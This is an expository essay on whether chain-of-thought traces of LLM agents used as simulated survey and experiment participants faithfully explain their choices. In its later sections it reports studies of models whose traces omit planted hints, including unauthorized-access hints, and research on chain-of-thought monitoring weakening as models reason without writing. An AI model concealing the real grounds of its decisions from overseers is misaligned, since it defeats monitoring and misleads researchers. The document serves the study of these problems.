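# Do the written reasons of LLM agents explain their decisions? Chain-of-thought as evidence in simulations of human choice

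## What LLM simulations promise and what it means for a reason to be faithful

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Economists, psychologists, political scientists and market researchers use LLMs as stand-ins for people. They describe a person in the prompt, pose a choice and record the answer. A model in this role is a *simulated participant*, and the description is its *persona*. Many simulated participants also write reasons before they answer. The text between question and answer is the *chain-of-thought*, or *trace*. Developers train *reasoning models* to write especially long traces through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good final answers.

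A trace often reads like a person thinking aloud, and researchers often treat it as a record of why the simulated participant chose as it did. It is unclear whether its reasons show what produced the model's decision, or whether they show anything about why people choose as they do.

### How a simulated participant works

In *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) define a decision context as *x* = (*u*, *s*), where *u* is a persona and *s* is a situation. Each context has a finite list of possible actions. In one of their examples, *u* is a 26-year-old graduate student in a big city, *s* asks which factor matters most in choosing a job, and the actions are salary, stability, personal interest and work-life balance. The researcher puts the persona, situation and actions into a prompt. The model then generates a trace, if instructed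 to, and names an action.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between a sure payment and a gamble. Option A pays $27 for sure. Option B pays $25 with a probability of 90% and $92 with a probability of 10%, so its expected value, the average over many plays, is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 92 = $31.70. Suppose the persona is a 45-year-old bus driver with two children and little in savings. An invented trace might read: "Option B is worth $31.70 on average, which is more than $27. But money is tight, and I would rather have a sum I can count on. I am risk-averse, so I choose A."

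A single run of this kind is weak evidence because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can lead to A in one run and B in the next. Wang and colleagues point out that people vary too. One person may answer the same survey question differently on two occasions, so any recorded answer is one draw from a distribution. They therefore ask a simulation to reproduce the whole distribution of choices. One measure of its error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and simulated probabilities. If 70% of people took the $27 and the model took it in every run, the distance would be ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, even though the model always made the most common choice.

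Researchers therefore repeat the exercise over many runs, personas or versions of the choice. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had 40 agents choose between a guaranteed 50 units of play money and an even chance of *n* units or nothing, with *n* ranging from 10 to 180. The two options have the same expected value at *n* = 100, so an agent that takes the gamble only when *n* is much larger is behaving cautiously. Repeated runs also show a limit on what a trace can explain. If two runs from an identical prompt end in different choices, the difference comes from the random draws and not from how cautious the bus driver is, because both runs start from the same probabilities.

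### What researchers use simulations for

LLM simulations have a wide range of uses. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) covers a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, five economic games, and an experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between two versions of the job. The survey asks households how an unexpected 10% rise or fall in earnings would change their spending, and offers seven possible answers. Companies are interested in simulated customers, and *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) examines simulated reactions to a sunscreen concept. Other researchers simulate the effects of laws that no country has tried.

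How closely LLMs' answers match those of people depends on the task. In support of the method, *Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025) cites a replication of 156 published vignette experiments, in which participants respond to short scenarios. The three LLMs tested recovered 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions between factors, and they tended to inflate the size of effects. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), written for the Pew Research Center, similarly found that synthetic survey respondents overstate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

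LLM simulations appeal to researchers partly because they might explain people's choices as well as predict them. *What People Almost Did* (Kim and Boggust, 2026) describes two pregnant women who both miss an automated health call, one because she shares a phone with her household and the other because she distrusts the caller. A simulation that predicts two missed calls is right about both women, but it doesn't help a health service decide what to change, since the first woman needs another channel and the second needs a reason to trust the service. In older agent-based models, the researcher wrote each agent's decision rule by hand and so knew why the agent acted. An LLM agent has no such rule, so researchers rely heavily on its reasoning trace to explain what it did.

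### Traces as a view into the decision

Zhang and Zhu state most plainly the hope that an LLM's written reasons will show how it decides. They simulated China's market for medical data, in which hospitals sell to AI firms and almost no prices are public. To estimate what each side would pay or accept, they ran a discrete choice experiment on a DeepSeek model, varying the features of offers and inferring from the model's choices how much each feature mattered. As head of procurement at an AI firm, the model chose in each of 24 rounds to buy one of two data offers or nothing. As head of a hospital, it accepted or refused 24 offers that differed in price, volume, legal risk and strictness of enforcement. Zhang and Zhu picked DeepSeek partly because its chain-of-thought gives "a transparent window into the decision-making calculus" of such tasks, and they argue that the logged reasons make their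 estimates more credible in law and policy.

Zhang and Zhu's prompt requires a fixed format with three fields, listed as round, choice and reason, and limits the reason to 20 words. A language model writes from left to right, so if it fills in the fields in that order, it writes the choice before the reason, and the written reason cannot have contributed to the choice. The log then holds a *rationale*, a stated reason for a decision, written after the decision was made. If every logged reason were false, the claim to transparency would fail, but the legal conclusion that welfare peaks when the buyer of the data is liable for harm would still hold, because it rests on weights Zhang and Zhu estimated from the choices.

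*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons a larger role. In its main game, a player receives $10 and may send any part of it to a stranger, who receives three times the amount sent and may return some or none. GPT-4 wrote 53 personas for the agents, and each agent stated its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming a sum. Xie and colleagues count an agent as showing trust only if it sends a positive amount within its budget and its stated reasoning makes sense of that amount. One persona expressed a "strong belief in the goodness of humanity" and sent all $10. Another, an analyst, noted that it knew nothing about the other player and sent $5.

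The study's evidence that the agents do not send random amounts is that their stated reasons match the amounts they send. This match does count against pure randomness, but it does not show whether the belief in human goodness determined the amount. A persona's occupation or a habit of picking round numbers could have produced the same $10, and the agent could have written a belief to fit it. The study also compares behavior across games, which does not depend on interpreting the written reasons. GPT-4 agents sent an average of $6.90 when the stranger could return money and $6.30 when the stranger could not. People sent an average of $6.00 and $3.60, respectively.

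Zhu and colleagues treat the trace as evidence about human psychology, describing it as "a verbalized account of underlying cognitive mechanisms". Their model reasons about a gamble without playing a persona, then predicts what share of people will choose each option. In training, it earns a reward of one minus the gap between the predicted and actual shares, plus a small bonus for format. When they sorted the reasons in the traces, the most common were expected-value calculation and risk aversion, each accounting for roughly 29% to 36% of the individual thoughts. They take this to suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of human choice. However, the reward does not depend on whether the stated reasons match what any person was thinking.

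Fan and colleagues list chain-of-thought prompting as one way to open the "black box" of an LLM agent, but they also warn that after-the-fact explanations rarely reflect a model's true reasoning.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the usual vocabulary for this problem. An explanation of a model's output is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind that output, and *plausible* if it convinces a human reader. A simulated participant's trace is therefore faithful if it reports the factors and steps that actually produced the decision. The bus driver's trace is plausible because it fits the persona and the choice, and many people with little money would say something similar, but this does not show whether it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020)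 uses a definition under which an interpretation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct.

Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes an accurate description of the model's decision process from a sound argument for the answer. Suppose the model miscalculates the expected value of Option B as $26.70, writes that figure down and takes the $27 because it is more. The trace is wrong but faithful, because it reports the calculation that led to the choice. Now suppose the trace gives the correct $31.70 and cites risk aversion, but the model actually favours whichever option comes first in the prompt. Every line of that trace is defensible, but it is unfaithful because risk aversion did not affect the choice.

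Many cases will lie between these. Caution may have influenced the decision, and so may the persona's sex, which doesn't appear in the trace. An *unverbalized factor* like this is something in the input that shifts the decision but isn't among the stated reasons. It leaves the trace incomplete even if everything in the trace is true. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and call for graded criteria.

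"I am risk-averse" explains the choice of the $27 only if the aversion is fairly strong. A risk-averse chooser prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff, and will give up some of that average to avoid the risk. Economists model this by assigning each sum *x* a utility *u*(*x*), with a curve that flattens as *x* grows, and assuming that the chooser picks the option with the higher average utility. The more the curve flattens, the stronger the aversion. If *u*(*x*) = ln *x*, Option B is worth as much as a sure $28.48, so the chooser takes the gamble despite being risk-averse. If *u*(*x*) = −1/*x*, the curve flattens faster and Option B is worth only $26.96, so the chooser takes the $27.

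A rival account fits just as well. Option B pays less than Option A nine times out of ten, so someone who picks whichever option usually pays more will choose A even without disliking risk. The two accounts predict different choices if the top prize rises from $92 to $1,000. Option B is then worth $27.70 to the chooser with *u*(*x*) = −1/*x*, who switches to it, while the chooser who follows the simple rule stays with A.

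The model's stated reason is the real one only if something in its computation responds to the spread of the payoffs as risk aversion would, and that response tipped the decision. Its choices should then change with the prizes and the odds, but not with the order of the options. The model may have settled on A before writing the first word of the trace. The trace still gives the true reason if the spread of the payoffs settled the choice, even though writing it down contributed nothing to the decision. If the model chose A on other grounds, the trace is a *post-hoc rationalization*, a set of reasons composed to fit a decision already made.

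### The model's reasons and people's reasons

Even a trace that met all these conditions would explain only the model's decision. Real bus drivers might turn down the gamble for different reasons. Kim and Boggust distinguish faithfulness, the match between a trace and the model's computation, from representational adequacy, the match between a trace and the reasoning of the people it stands for. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, connects the dispute to two older problems in the philosophy of science. The first is epistemic opacity, which means that nobody knows the steps that lead from the model's input to its output. The second is scientific representation, or what justifies studying one thing to learn about another. Researchers whom Flórez Sánchez calls trustful accept a good match with human data as sufficient. Distrustful researchers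 also want evidence about the model's internal processing, because a flawed procedure can produce correct results.

The two questions can have different answers. A model might faithfully report that it calculated an expected value to the cent, which few bus drivers would do. Or its trace might match what bus drivers say word for word, even though the order of the options determined its choice. The match would then reveal nothing about how the model chose. Kim and Boggust accept that when a trace is unfaithful, adequacy measures only how well the model's rationalization matches human reasons. A researcher can learn from a trace why people choose only if the trace matches the model's computation and that computation matches, at some useful level of detail, what goes on in people. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that explaining a decision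 takes more evidence than predicting it or supplying a sensible rationale.

The sunscreen study gives early evidence that LLM reasons can fail to match human reasons, whether or not they explain the LLM's own decisions. In that one concept test, reasons drawn from people's own rationales improved the prediction of their answers, but LLM-produced reasons did not reliably reproduce the same link between reason and answer. Human reasons are also an imperfect standard for comparison, because people have only partial access to them. In the call-centre experiment, the economists Mas and Pallais estimated that 25–30% of the human participants were not paying attention and chose at random, so there were no reasons behind those choices for a simulation to match.

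## What written reasoning can do inside a language model

A trace can explain a decision only if it helped produce that decision or describes something that did. Its possible role in producing the decision depends on how a language model generates text.

### Generation one token at a time

Almost all current LLMs are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer updates the numbers at every position, partly by drawing in information from earlier positions. These numbers are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the network converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is a *forward pass*. The software then draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and starts another pass on the longer text.

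Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a recursion. If *S*₀ is the prompt and *M* is the model together with its random draw, then

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ),

where ⊕ means joining the new token to the end. For the bus driver choosing between a sure $27 and a gamble, *S*₀ holds the persona and the two options, *S*₁ adds the word "Option", *S*₂ adds "B", and so on until the model names its choice. Nothing but the sequence of tokens passes from one run to the next. In practice the software also stores activations from earlier passes to save time, but the store holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.

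Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word before each lapse. That person would write down intermediate results. They might also do several sums in their head and write only the last one, or use abbreviations that nobody else could read.

The analogy leaves out that a transformer's activations over earlier words come out the same at every pass, and that later positions can draw on them. While the model writes "money is tight", it can also work out something unrelated at the positions of those words, such as which option the prompt lists first. The result can affect later words even though the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

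### The trace as working memory

Every pass runs through the same number of layers, which limits how many steps can depend on one another within a pass. Suppose a ball sits under one of five cups and the prompt lists fifty swaps. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it through each swap, but a long enough list will need more steps than the network has layers. A model that writes a trace can record the ball's position after each swap, so the next pass only has to read the latest position and apply one more swap.

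Two theoretical papers from 2024 made this precise. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the gain depends on how the length of the trace grows with the length of the input. If the trace grows only logarithmically, it adds little. If it grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can track a changing state such as the ball's position, and if it grows polynomially, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* tokens can reproduce any circuit of about *T* logic gates. These proofs show what a transformer with suitably chosen weights could do with a trace, but not what a trained model does with its trace or whether a person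 could read the intermediate tokens.

A third paper from that year, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, showed that the tokens need not mean anything to improve a model's answers. They trained transformers to write a row of dots in place of reasoning, and the dots let the models solve two algorithmic tasks that they could not solve when they answered immediately. A dot carries no intermediate result, so the benefit came from the extra positions, where the network could do more computation in parallel. The models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improved the math performance of recent LLMs that wrote no reasoning. Therefore, if a model answers better after writing a trace, that alone does not show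 that the meaning of the words caused the improvement.

### Two routes from the prompt to the decision

Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the trace and *a* the decision. The probability of a decision is the sum over all the traces the model might write:

*p*(*a* | *x*) = Σ_c *p*(*c* | *x*) · *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes trace *c* after reading prompt *x*, and the second is the probability that it then decides on *a*. The second factor still contains *x* because the model reads both the prompt and the trace when it produces the decision. The prompt can therefore change the decision even if the trace stays the same.

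In the bus driver example, suppose the model writes only two kinds of trace, cautious and bold.

| Prompt | Probability of a cautious trace | Takes the $27 after a cautious trace | Takes the $27 after a bold trace | Takes the $27 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Options in reverse order | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Wealthy persona | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

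Reversing the options and making the persona wealthy have almost the same effect on the choice. Wealth affects the choice by changing the reasons in the trace. The model writes cautious reasons half as often, and its choices follow them just as closely. Reversing the options leaves the mixture of reasons unchanged, so a researcher who read every trace would find no sign of the reversal.

A factor can also affect the decision through the trace without being mentioned in it. If the reversed order had made the model write cautious reasons less often, the order would have acted entirely through the first factor, yet it need not have been mentioned in any trace. The same is true of the persona's sex or name. A trace records the reasons the model wrote but not what in the prompt made those reasons likely, so ruling out the bypass would not by itself rule out unverbalized factors.

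At one extreme, *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*) is the same for every trace, so the written reasons don't affect the decision. At the other, the prompt affects the decision only through the trace. Researchers can estimate where a model lies between the two by editing its trace or its prompt. If a prompt asks for the choice before the reason, as Zhang and Zhu's appears to do, the written reason comes too late to affect the choice and isn't part of the sum.

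The formula also shows when a trace explains why two runs of the same prompt ended differently. With the original prompt in the table, the model writes bold traces only a fifth of the time, but more than half of the runs that take the gamble contain one. A researcher could rightly attribute the gamble in such a run to the bold reasons, but only chance would explain why the run contained them.

### When a model has to write

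Calculating the gamble's expected value takes two multiplications, which the network can do in parallel, and an addition. The model then compares the result with $27. A model that follows a cruder rule and picks whichever option usually pays more only has to compare $27 with $25. Either calculation may be short enough to fit into a single pass, so the model may not need a trace. Comparing two variable-rate mortgages month by month over thirty years is much more likely to need written working, because each month's balance depends on the one before.

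Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace matters. They gave math problems to small versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model, and cut the traces at every step. They had the model write 50 new endings from each cut and measured the share that reached the original answer. They call a step consequential if it changes that share by more than 10 percentage points, allowing for sampling error. In one trace on a geometry problem, the model twice wondered, in nearly the same words, whether it had made a mistake. The first check changed nothing, but in the second the model found a wrong sign, which raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

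Consequential steps were fairly rare. Traces on the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one, while traces on easier problems often contained none. Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models in the "thinking" mode that produces long traces, did better mainly because the right answer was already likely from the start. With thinking mode on, the right answer was more likely than not at every step in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with it off.

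Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but their measurement does not support a claim that strong, because the new endings also contained written reasoning. A high share at the outset means that most of the traces the model might write lead to the same answer, which is a high *p*(*a* | *x*) in the formula above. It does not mean that the model could have answered without writing. Someone who is good at long division will almost certainly get the right result, but still needs to work it out on paper.

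Results from mathematics apply only partly to simulated choices, because these choices have no correct answer. Most of them take few steps, like the easy mathematics problems. But when a model is almost evenly split between a sure sum and a gamble, a chance phrase early in the trace can tip the decision, even though the model could have decided without writing anything.

A necessary trace can still be incomplete. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so a program that writes the sequence one number at a time needs the first five to compute the sixth: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. The program needs the written numbers, but they don't show the multiplication or addition. Another program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second.

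Something similar could happen with the bus driver. Even if a weak model had to write $31.70 to get the expected value right, it would still have to weigh a higher average against a nine-in-ten chance of getting less than $27. That weighing takes very little computation, so the model wouldn't have to write it out. The persona's age or sex could affect the weighing in the same forward pass that produces the choice. The trace would then have to include the arithmetic but could omit the preference, which is usually what the researcher wants to learn about.

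### Stored state or readable reasoning

Levy and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a trace as the stored state of a computation rather than as a report of it. A stored state has to contain only what the next step needs, and many different computations could have left the same state behind. The model also doesn't have to use the state in the way a reader would understand it. Their example is a program that adds 10 to every Catalan number it writes and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, but finds the sixth number as well as a program that writes the numbers unchanged. By analogy, "I am risk-averse" might lead later passes towards Option A for reasons that have little to do with the spread of the payoffs.

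They also see a difficulty in using one text both to support the model's computation and to explain it to a reader. The most useful notes for the next pass may be repetitive or cryptic, while a clear narrative may leave out what the computation needs. They allow that training on ordinary language may lead models to use words in something like their usual sense, but leave open how strong this tendency is.

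Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, are more hopeful. They want to catch AI systems that intend to misbehave, and they argue that reading traces is worthwhile for this even though it will miss some cases. They point out that prompting a model to think out loud moves more of the relevant computation into natural language. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) explained that a transformer has to write out its reasoning on difficult tasks because it cannot fit the work into its layers. Similarly, Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well.

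Both sides accept that traces contribute to a model's computation and that they can omit things. They disagree about how far the ordinary meaning of the words can be trusted. The examples of private codes show that this meaning could mislead, but not how often it does. The argument from necessity covers only the parts of a computation that are too long for the model's layers to complete without written steps. That may be enough for a safety monitor looking for signs of a long and complicated plan, but a researcher who wants to know how much the risk of the gamble counted against its higher average payoff needs a more complete account.

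Korbak and colleagues also distinguish ordinary chat models that reason because the prompt tells them to from models trained to reason. An ordinary chat model's trace is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Reasoning models learn to write traces that lead to good final answers, so their traces can become part of the computation that produces the answer. The distinction matters for simulations because the GPT-4 agents that stated their beliefs and intentions before sending money to a stranger were ordinary chat models. Such a model has learned to produce text like a generous-sounding belief, whether or not the belief affects how much money it sends.

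### How much models now do without writing

The argument from necessity weakens as models learn to do more reasoning in their layers. ryan_greenblatt estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5, with no written reasoning, could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. That time had been doubling every nine months.

A year later the figure was far higher. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. One of AISI's tests measures the hardest mathematics a model can do without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would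 take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times measure difficulty for people, not how long the models took. Comparison with ryan_greenblatt's test is rough, since the problems and scoring may differ, but at one doubling every nine months, models would have taken until 2028 to go from 3.5 minutes to 40.

A model that can do this does not need a trace to compare $31.70 with $27. It probably does not need one for most choices that researchers give simulated participants, such as how much of $10 to send to a stranger or which of seven answers to give about household spending. The test does not directly measure simulated decisions, because persona-based choices lack the definite answers that mathematics problems have. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a current model must have reasoned in words because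 the choice was too complicated to make otherwise.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, is part of the reason models get better at reasoning without a written trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this improvement to lower perplexity in the base model (the model as it stands after pretraining). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If a model gives the actual next tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ), so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress on this measure is key to understanding advances in AI generally. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, finds a strong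 correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without writing. If this pattern continues, ordinary progress will improve reasoning without a trace even if no developer aims for it.

OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning. One candidate is the looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Each loop allows more dependent steps within a single pass, which relaxes the limit that made written working necessary. The news site The Information has reported that GPT-6 Astra is built this way, as draganover notes. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the site's account of a new technique behind the model. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and says this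 was unintended.

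## Experiments that change the input and check the stated reasons

A researcher can test whether a trace leaves something out by changing a single detail of the prompt and seeing whether the decision changes. For example, the researcher could run the prompt about the bus driver choosing between a sure $27 and a gamble many times with a man as the persona and many times with a woman, keeping everything else the same. If the two personas take the $27 at clearly different rates, the persona's sex affects the decision. The researcher then reads the traces, and if sex seldom appears in them as a reason, it is an unverbalized factor.

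This design works on any model that shows its trace, because it doesn't require access to the model's activations. It also doesn't require a complete account of why the model decided as it did, which nobody has. The researcher knows one cause, because they put it in the prompt, and checks whether the trace mentions it.

### Planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test for chain-of-thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by a few worked examples. In one version, they reordered the examples' options so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the new question, even when it was wrong, and wrote traces justifying that choice without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 reasoning tasks, such cues cut accuracy by as much as 36%. On a task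 about social bias, the models justified stereotyped answers in their traces without mentioning the stereotype's influence.

In a post about *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), Turpin reports that otherwise normal reasoning often went wrong near the end, through a caveat or a mistake. The answer followed from that caveat, but the planted cue had made the caveat likely. Turpin also notes that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a trace that mentions the cue may omit other causes.

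Reasoning models might do better, because their traces can help them find the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes how Chen and colleagues tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, and then gave an answer. When the models used a hint, Claude's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

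Chen and colleagues then trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems to make it rely more on its trace. The mention rate rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time in most of the test scenarios.

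Anthropic cautions that the questions were easy enough to answer without a trace, and that a harder task might force a model to write down its real reasoning. But models can probably make most simulated choices without a trace too.

### How the mention rate depends on the test

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options. The other five added text, and in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs with those five hints, the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the traces from these runs and classified 69.7% of them as presenting the answer as dependent on the hint. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had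 almost no relation to model size.

The models tended to acknowledge hints that involved rule-breaking more often than hints that applied social pressure. When the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation, 35.5% of the influenced traces acknowledged the claim. The rate was 53.9% for a professor's opinion, 77.7% for hints that revealed the grading key, and 79.4% for hints from a stolen answer key.

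Young also scored the same cases in a second way, by searching the traces for keywords and sending the unclear ones to a panel of three other judge models. This raised the overall rate to 82.6% and changed the order of the models, as seven of the twelve show:

| Model | Keywords, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
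| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models by the keyword method but only seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. For the hint that gives a professor's opinion, the keyword method gives 97.3% and the Sonnet judge 53.9%. The keyword method accepts any trace that mentions the professor, while the Sonnet judge checks whether the answer rests on the professor's opinion. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares three methods on the same cases. Agreement between them fell to barely above chance on the professor hint.

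Three studies found quite different rates at which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints. Chen and colleagues found 39%, Young found 74.8%, and Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgment. A mention rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so a researcher can't apply it to a different simulation.

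Using a rough keyword count, Young also found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers that followed them. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a model may simply answer briefly after reasoning through the question at length. Either way, a study that logs only a one-line reason beside each choice, as Zhang and Zhu's did, can miss influences that appear in the full trace.

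### Ordinary questions without hints

Few real prompts contain a planted answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked instead for contradictions in answers to plain factual questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in which one answer has to be yes and the other no. Fifteen models, plus a pretrained model for comparison, answered each question ten times.

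In one example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, the model compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it should have answered yes by the same reasoning, but it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the trace shown for this second question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace is plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" on this kind of question and produced arguments to fit that answer.

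Arcuschin and colleagues count a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differs by at least 50 percentage points, the model leans towards yes or no by at least 5% across all questions of that type, and its errors go in the direction of that lean. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had two such pairs, or 0.04%. Its rate seems to be low partly because it was cautious and declined to answer some questions. With a much larger budget, it declined less often, sometimes invented grounds for a yes or no, and had a slightly higher rate of unfaithful pairs.

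A lean towards "no" is one possible explanation. Another is that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons faithfully from those facts to the wrong answer. For the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved only a change in the stated facts, such as a different release date for the same film. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues consider rationalization more likely overall, but do not claim to have established whether the answer or the reasons came first.

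Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also in the test by Chen and colleagues, where it omitted the hint 75% of the time. That rate is compatible with its rate here because the two are shares of different totals. A hint test counts omissions only among the cases in which a known cue changed the answer. The yes-or-no test counts contradictions among all the pairs, including the large majority where nothing pushed the model towards a wrong answer. In Young's results, for example, the models left out the hint in 30% of the runs that it influenced, but those omissions make up only about 10% of all the runs with a text hint.

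The tests also detect different things. A hint study checks whether the trace mentions a particular cause, whereas reversed questions reveal a bias only if it is strong enough to overturn most of the answers to one question. A low rate of unfaithfulness on reversed questions therefore does not show that a model would mention most of the factors that influence it. The reversed questions must also have right answers. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithfulness is harder to detect in matters of judgment, where good arguments may support different choices.

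### Decisions about jobs, loans and university places

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to matters of judgment. Seven models released in 2025 acted as a recruiter choosing whom to interview, a loan officer and a university admissions officer. The cases were 1,336 resumes, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 student applications. For each case, the model had to write a reasoning trace and then accept or reject the applicant.

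They define an unverbalized bias by two conditions. First, the factor must affect decisions, meaning that the model accepts significantly more cases under one version of the factor than under the other. Second, the model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs of cases in which its decision differs. Merely repeating a detail from the application doesn't count as citing it, but calling it irrelevant does. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

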